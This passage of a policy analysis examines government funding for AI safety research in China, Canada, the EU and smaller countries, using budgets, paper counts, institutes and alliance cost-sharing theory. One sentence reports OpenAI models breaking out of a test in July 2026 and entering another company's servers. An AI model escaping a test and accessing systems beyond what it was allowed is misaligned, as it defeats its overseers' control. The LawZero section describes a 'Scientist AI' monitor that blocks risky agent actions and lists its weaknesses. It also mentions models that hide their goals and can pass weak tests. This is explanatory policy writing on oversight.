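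The association has no published budget either, and a network of this kind may need little money of its own. If the Shanghai laboratory tests a model and presents the result under the association's name, the laboratory has probably paid for the test. The association can therefore let China take part in international meetings without adding to the research being done.

Government funding figures are much easier to find for AI development than for AI safety. In January 2025, for instance, state-backed investors set up a national AI industry fund with about 60 billion yuan, or more than $8 billion. The fund will invest in companies over several years, and it has no published share for safety.

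Charities do not fill the gap as they do in the United States. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has published a figure for AI safety. Foreign nonprofits must register an office or work through a Chinese partner, which makes it harder for large Western donors to help.

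### Counting papers instead of money

Instead of budget figures, outside analysts mainly use counts of safety papers, lists of the laboratories that publish them, and grant notices or the grant numbers that Chinese researchers usually print at the end of a paper.

Concordia AI has the longest series of counts of Chinese AI safety research. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes, its July 2026 report counted 28 key groups, and 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Twenty of the groups were at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

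The field has grown quickly, but these figures don't suggest that Xi's speech sped it up. The count rose by roughly 5% a month from early 2024 to June 2025, and by slightly less from then to April 2026. Researchers must have started many of the June 2025 papers before the Politburo met. The comparison is rough because the first count is a six-month average and the other two are for single months, which a conference deadline can inflate.

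A paper count is even harder to convert into a funding estimate. At April's pace, Chinese researchers would write 684 papers in a year. These would cost about $30 million in total at 300,000 yuan each, or nearly $100 million at a million yuan each. The count does not show which figure is closer to the truth, or how much of the money came from the state.

Lists of laboratories have a similar weakness, because a group joins the list once it has published enough, whether or not it has received a new grant. Grant numbers identify a funder but not the amount spent on safety, since one paper may list five grants and a professor may use a general computing grant for a safety project. Counting the full value of all five grants as safety funding would greatly overstate the total.

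All three methods also miss unpublished work. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, and found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that the companies could have tested other models privately, so the result is good evidence of secrecy but only weak evidence of how much testing takes place. The methods can also overstate safety work, since a university that rewards publication may produce many small papers with little effect on safety.

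Carnegie researchers have instead studied the people and institutions involved. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that concern about AI safety grew first among China's elite scientists and then began to reach senior policymakers. In July 2024 a major party document called for oversight systems to ensure AI's safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the new association's emergence as a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. This approach helps explain who influences policy but does not provide a spending total.

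Xi's April 2025 remarks on monitoring and early warning may be an example of that influence. The newsletter ChinaTalk observed that they resembled documents the association had circulated in Paris.

### The case that statements steer money

There are good reasons to expect a Chinese leader's statement to lead to funding more reliably than a speech by an American president. The party controls the government, the legislature does not reject budgets, and the state runs most leading universities. Officials' careers depend partly on carrying out the leadership's priorities. Private donors are too few to set a different agenda.

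In Chinese industrial policy, a national plan can quickly prompt local governments to announce funding. Within a year of the central government's 2017 plan for world leadership in AI, Tianjin announced a fund of 100 billion yuan for the industry. The announcement doesn't prove that the money was spent, but few American cities would respond to a White House plan in that way.

Local officials have less to gain from safety research than from AI companies. A successful company brings jobs and tax revenue to their city, but the benefits of a better test for deception in AI models are not confined to the city, and the test may embarrass the company. Xi's April 2025 remarks also combined the warning about risk with a call for financial support and government purchasing to develop AI, so a mayor could follow his instructions by building a data centre instead of funding safety research.

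A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon (*AI Safety in China*). A science official who agreed with that ranking would probably fund work on fraud or cyberattacks first.

### Content control and diplomacy

The other reading is that the statements mainly serve purposes other than safety research. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in an official document it can cover a model that resists control, a leak of personal data or a chatbot that criticises the party. A technical standard from 2024 requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and its list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". The advocacy group HRIC (2026) cites research showing that political requirements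 have become more common in such standards.

This makes any Chinese total for "AI safety" hard to compare with a British one. Censorship and safety techniques overlap, since a method that stops a model from discussing a banned protest may also stop it from explaining how to make a pathogen. A grant for censorship could therefore help safety research, though it would do little to show whether a model has hidden goals.

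The statements are also useful in diplomacy. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, describes China's claim that AI safety is a "global public good" as a challenge to Western dominance. Economists use that term to argue for public funding, but China uses it to argue that a few rich countries should not write the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and entered another company's servers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong (2026) then blamed America's market-led approach for giving safety too little attention.

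Beijing does not favour slowing down, however. In September 2026 its foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slower pace as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That month the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which requires a research budget.

Diplomacy does not fully explain the warnings, because some of the resulting rules impose costs on Chinese companies. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from bad behaviour, and listed "operational loss of control" among the risks. Developers may have to do some research to comply, but they would pay for it themselves. The evidence for the whole period is consistent with the government taking the risk seriously enough to regulate, but it does not show that the warnings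 have increased public funding for research.

### Applying the four questions

Chinese researchers were already publishing frontier safety papers regularly by early 2024, and the party document, the first safety framework and the association all predate the April 2025 Politburo session. The November 2026 statements are only weeks old, too recent to have produced grants.

Without a sum, nobody can tell whether the government has kept a promise to fund safety research. It is just as hard to tell whether any of the money is new. A university may have hired a safety researcher because of Xi's remarks or just given an existing project a more fashionable title, and a count of papers would not show which.

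Xi has led the party since 2012 and is still in office, so it is too early to tell whether a programme would outlast him. The calls for research proposals under the five-year plan that runs to 2030 will be a better test of whether warnings lead to funding. A call on loss of control of AI, with a budget and a list of winners, would link a warning to a grant, which nothing in the published record now does.

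## Canada and the European Union: safety as a small part of a large AI budget

Canada, unlike China, publishes figures for its AI safety funding. In April 2024, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced CA$2.4 billion for AI, including CA$50 million (about 2%) for a safety institute. In 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, warned of the risk of human extinction from AI. The EU then passed a detailed AI law but spent little on safety research.

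### The 2024 package

Trudeau mainly wanted to protect Canada's position in the AI industry. In the Prime Minister's announcement, the government put spending on AI and digital research since 2017 at more than CA$2 billion, but said that other countries were now investing heavily, especially in computing. Most of the new package was a response to that. *Canada Looking to Maintain “Competitive Edge” in AI with $2.4 Billion Commitment*, a summary by the law firm Goodmans, lists CA$2 billion for computing, CA$200 million for start-ups and the use of AI in important industries, and CA$100 million to help smaller businesses. Workers whose jobs AI might affect were to get CA$50 million, the same as the safety institute.

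The institute's funding works out to CA$10 million a year for five years. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers who face questions in Parliament, justifies the funding by citing the Bletchley summit declaration, including its warning that AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. When the government opened the institute in November 2024, it emphasised more familiar kinds of misuse, such as disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference (Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024)).

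### What the institute has funded

Of the CA$50 million, CA$27 million goes to outside researchers through grants from CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs much of Canada's national AI strategy (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). The other CA$23 million is for the institute's own staff and for projects that the government directs through the National Research Council.

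CIFAR awarded its grant money slowly at first. In June 2025 it gave ten projects CA$100,000 each for one year, enough to help pay for one or two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). It also gave two larger research networks CA$700,000 each. Together, these awards make up the CA$2.4 million that Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports for 2025. That is 9% of the grant budget, and less than half of the CA$5.4 million CIFAR would award each year if it spread the budget evenly over five years.

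The two networks received more than half of the money. One studies AI systems that treat speakers of some dialects unfairly, and the other aims to protect courts from AI-generated material (Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). Both problems already exist, which fits the directors' plan to start with current and emerging risks and set aside the threat to human survival for now.

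Canada also funds alignment research through Britain's Alignment Project. CIFAR committed CA$1 million, and four Canadian projects will each get up to CA$165,000 a year (Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If all four received the maximum, the CA$1 million would last about a year and a half.

### A change of leader and of tone

Mark Carney, from the same party as Trudeau, became prime minister in March 2025 and soon appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon spent his first few months urging businesses to adopt AI and promised "light, tight, right" regulation, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Trudeau's AI bill had lapsed that January, when he suspended Parliament, and Solomon did not revive it in its old form.

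The change of tone did not visibly harm the institute. CIFAR announced its first grants within weeks of Solomon's appointment, and Canada joined the Alignment Project in July (Government of Canada (2025)). In February 2026, Solomon told an audience in New Delhi that safety research "cannot be an afterthought".

The government's new AI strategy followed in June 2026. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, puts its total spending at CA$2.3 billion. The safety institute is again to get CA$50 million, almost the same share as two years earlier. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reports CA$130 million for turning AI research into products, more than twice the safety institute's funding.

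The strategy's goals help explain safety's small share of the AI budget. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and only 12% of businesses use it. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, and treats safety largely as a way to earn the public's trust. It also plans a label for trustworthy products, which may be as useful for earning trust as research on controlling future systems. The institute's money is to "expand" its work, which suggests that it is in addition to the first CA$50 million rather than the same money announced again.

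### LawZero

Canada's largest commitment to AI safety is to a single nonprofit, LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded in Montréal in June 2025. By August 2025 it had raised more than US$35 million, including a grant from the Gates Foundation (The Logic, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). In February 2026 Solomon said the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). On 16 September Canada and Germany announced CA$300 million for LawZero, of which Germany is paying half, or €100 million (Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an AFP report). LawZero (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" CA$300 million, so it may receive less.

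| Date | Canadian money for safety | Wider package | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | CA$50 million for the institute | CA$2.4 billion | 2.1% |
| June 2026 | CA$50 million for the institute | CA$2.3 billion | 2.2% |
| September 2026 | Up to CA$150 million for LawZero | Announced separately | – |

If Canada pays its full CA$150 million, LawZero will get three times what the institute received in 2024. Adding the CA$150 million to the June money would raise the safety share of Canada's 2026 AI commitments to 8–9%, depending on whether the CA$2.3 billion already includes it.

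LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to make predictions without having goals of its own. It could be used to supervise AI agents. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's computers proposes to delete some old backups. Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance that this would cause serious harm, which is above the hospital's limit of 0.1%, so it blocks the deletion. Without goals of its own, Scientist AI should have no motive to help the agent deceive people.

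The idea has weaknesses. The estimates have to be accurate in situations nobody has seen before, which is when supervision matters most. Scientist AI also has to understand what the agents are doing, so it may need to be nearly as capable as they are. And someone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, then carrying out the answers.

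LawZero wants so much computing power partly to keep up with commercial agents. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that LawZero will set up dedicated infrastructure with two Canadian data-centre companies and open an office in Berlin. Solomon said the investment would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". The funding therefore serves industrial policy as well as safety research, and officials could count the same dollars towards both.

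LawZero became a nonprofit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. Two governments have now promised it about six times what it had raised from donors by August 2025. A multi-year agreement that guaranteed its right to publish would protect it better than its nonprofit status does. Because the award is so large, much of Canada's safety spending also depends on one team's approach. CIFAR's small grants spread that risk across many teams.

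### Von der Leyen's statements and the EU's money

In her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023, von der Leyen quoted a statement on extinction risk that AI researchers and executives had signed that spring. She proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. She also offered start-ups the use of Europe's public supercomputers, but named no sum for safety research.

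Her main funding announcement, at the Paris summit in February 2025, was about industry. She presented a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe, of which companies had pledged €150 billion. The EU would provide the other €50 billion, at first from existing programmes. The plan included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. That May she told a conference on the EU budget that AI might approach human reasoning the following year, not around 2050 as people had once expected. She used this to argue for a more flexible budget. Dozens of scientists later asked her to withdraw the forecast, which they said relied on claims by the heads of AI companies.

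The table compares some of the EU's safety funding with its spending on computing and capabilities.

| Programme | Year | Approximate sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA, a network of universities and companies | 2022 | €7.5 million | Secure and safe AI |
| Research call | 2024 | €15 million | Robust and transparent AI |
| Research call in the same round | 2024 | €50 million | More capable large models |
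| AI Office safety contracts | 2025 | €9 million | Tests and risk assessment |
| Gigafactories | 2025 | €20 billion, public and private | Computing |

The three safety items total less than 0.2% of the gigafactory plan. This comparison is rough, because the EU also pays for other safety work through general science grants. The two calls from 2024 are easier to compare, since both funded research and opened in the same round. In those calls, the Commission offered more than three times as much for making large models more capable as for making AI robust and transparent.

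The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the law on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists, and only one of its units specialised in safety. It started with about €46.5 million from existing programmes. Its €9 million in safety contracts covers six areas, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the contracts run for three years, each area will get about €500,000 a year, enough for a small team that tests models but not for a research programme.

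### Why a regulator may spend little on research

A regulator can make companies pay for work that a voluntary institute has to do itself. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developers' spending on these tests doesn't appear in any public budget, and the AI Office mainly needs people who can judge the evidence and order corrections.

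Defenders of this arrangement can point to medicine, where drug companies pay for trials, a regulator examines the results, and separate agencies fund basic research. This separation means officials do not have to judge a test they invented or a laboratory they finance. The arrangement also fits the EU's legal powers, because national security belongs to the member states. A national institute is therefore better suited than the Commission to run tests that use secret information about weapons.

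The comparison with medicine works less well for new kinds of risk. Drug regulators inherited decades of work on how to run a trial, but nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI model is hiding its goals. If the best available test is weak, a company can pass it with little effort and still obey the law. The company also has little reason to develop a harder test that its own model might fail. Someone else has to fund that research, and the EU's funding calls for it have been small. The division of labour is sound in principle, but the EU has developed its regulation much faster than the research.

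Member states may supply more of the research. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to found its own AI Safety and Security Institute, but Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) write in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that its scope is unsettled. They argue for a limited company rather than an ordinary public agency, partly because of pay.

Von der Leyen spoke about AI risk again on 16 September 2026, the day Canada and Germany announced their funding for LawZero, and said she would invite the leading AI companies to talks about slowing down. The European half of LawZero's funding came from the German government, not the EU.

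### Other national institutes

Several smaller economies have founded institutes on budgets closer to Canada's than to Britain's.

| Country | Founding statement | Published budget | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, December 2023 | Part of its host agency's budget | Open since February 2024 |
| South Korea | President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Seoul summit, May 2024 | 10–20 billion won a year, tentative (about $7–14 million) | Open since November 2024; a law in force since January 2026 provides for it |
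| Singapore | The government gave an existing university centre the role in May 2024 | S$10 million a year (about $8 million) | Open at Nanyang Technological University |
| Australia | Ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years (about $5 million a year) | Due to start work in early 2026 |
| India | IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, January 2025 | Possibly 20 crore rupees in total (about $2 million) | A hub that links universities and other bodies |

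Only the Japanese and South Korean institutes began with a statement by a head of government. Both still exist, although the leaders who announced them have left office. South Korea's constitutional court removed Yoon in April 2025. Singapore avoided the cost of a new organisation by giving the job to a centre that already had staff and money.

### Sharing the cost between countries

Safety research is a public good among countries as well as companies. A small country can use published tests whether or not it helped pay for them. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained how this affects military spending in NATO. The largest member gains so much from the common defence that it will pay for much of it alone, so the smaller members can contribute less than their share.

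Suppose a safety project costs $50 million and brings the world $1 billion in benefits, which countries share in proportion to their economic output. The United States would gain about $260 million, Germany $40 million and Canada $20 million. The United States would benefit from funding the project alone. Neither Germany nor Canada would, but their combined gain of $60 million exceeds the cost, so both could benefit from funding it together.

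An equal split would still be a bad deal for Canada, which would pay $25 million for a benefit of $20 million. Canada would need either to pay a smaller share of the cost or to get an extra benefit at home. The LawZero agreement gives both Germany and Canada such benefits. Germany's money pays for research at the new German site, while Canada keeps the headquarters and gains computing infrastructure. Canada's CA$1 million for the Alignment Project also pays for Canadian researchers. Such arrangements make joint funding easier to defend to taxpayers, but they can lead governments to fund a weaker project at home instead of a better one abroad.

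Small countries have other reasons to fund safety research. They need some experts of their own to understand foreign results, and relying on the United States is risky because its testing centre receives at most $10 million a year. A country with nothing to offer may also hear less from its allies. In October 2026 Canada and Britain agreed to share more information on advanced models, including through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and to explore exchanging staff, but they announced no joint budget (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)).

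Solomon has discussed a more ambitious arrangement, an international organisation for AI safety, with ministers from other G7 countries (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). It could be funded like CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members contribute roughly in proportion to national income. If the G7 countries split a budget of $500 million a year in proportion to economic output, the United States would owe about $300 million and Canada about $20 million. Without the United States, Canada would owe more than $50 million.

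The EU already has a version of this system. Member states must pay into the common budget, so none can avoid funding a research programme that the others want. Since 2024, Canadian researchers have been able to compete for part of the EU's research money in return for a Canadian contribution. A joint safety programme could use that arrangement without a new treaty if the Commission published a large enough call for proposals.

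### Canada and the EU on the four questions

Canada's first CA$50 million came five months after it signed the Bletchley declaration, so the summit may have influenced the funding. Trudeau announced the institute and its budget together, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of his statement from that of the decision behind it. The order is clearer for LawZero, since the government signed its letter of intent by February 2026, long before AI researchers' public warnings that September. Five days before the letter became public, Canada and Germany had also signed a declaration on cooperation in AI (Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026)). Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models on 21 September, after the funding announcement, so his signature cannot explain the funding.

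Both Canadian leaders' governments named sums specifically for safety, which Obama's and Xi's governments did not. The first CA$50 million was new money for a new institute, and the second probably was too. The institute has survived a change of prime minister, but the same party has governed since it was founded. LawZero's funding is too recent to judge.

In the EU, some safety research, including ELSA, predates von der Leyen's 2023 speech, as does the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Her statements came with large sums for computing and industry but none for safety research, and the AI Office started with money from existing programmes. She is still in office, so it is too early to know whether the spending will outlast her. The AI Act is more secure than any of the grants, because a new Commission president could not repeal it without the European Parliament and the member states.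 The Commission has proposed €175 billion for research in the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and the calls for proposals under that budget will show whether safety gets a larger share.
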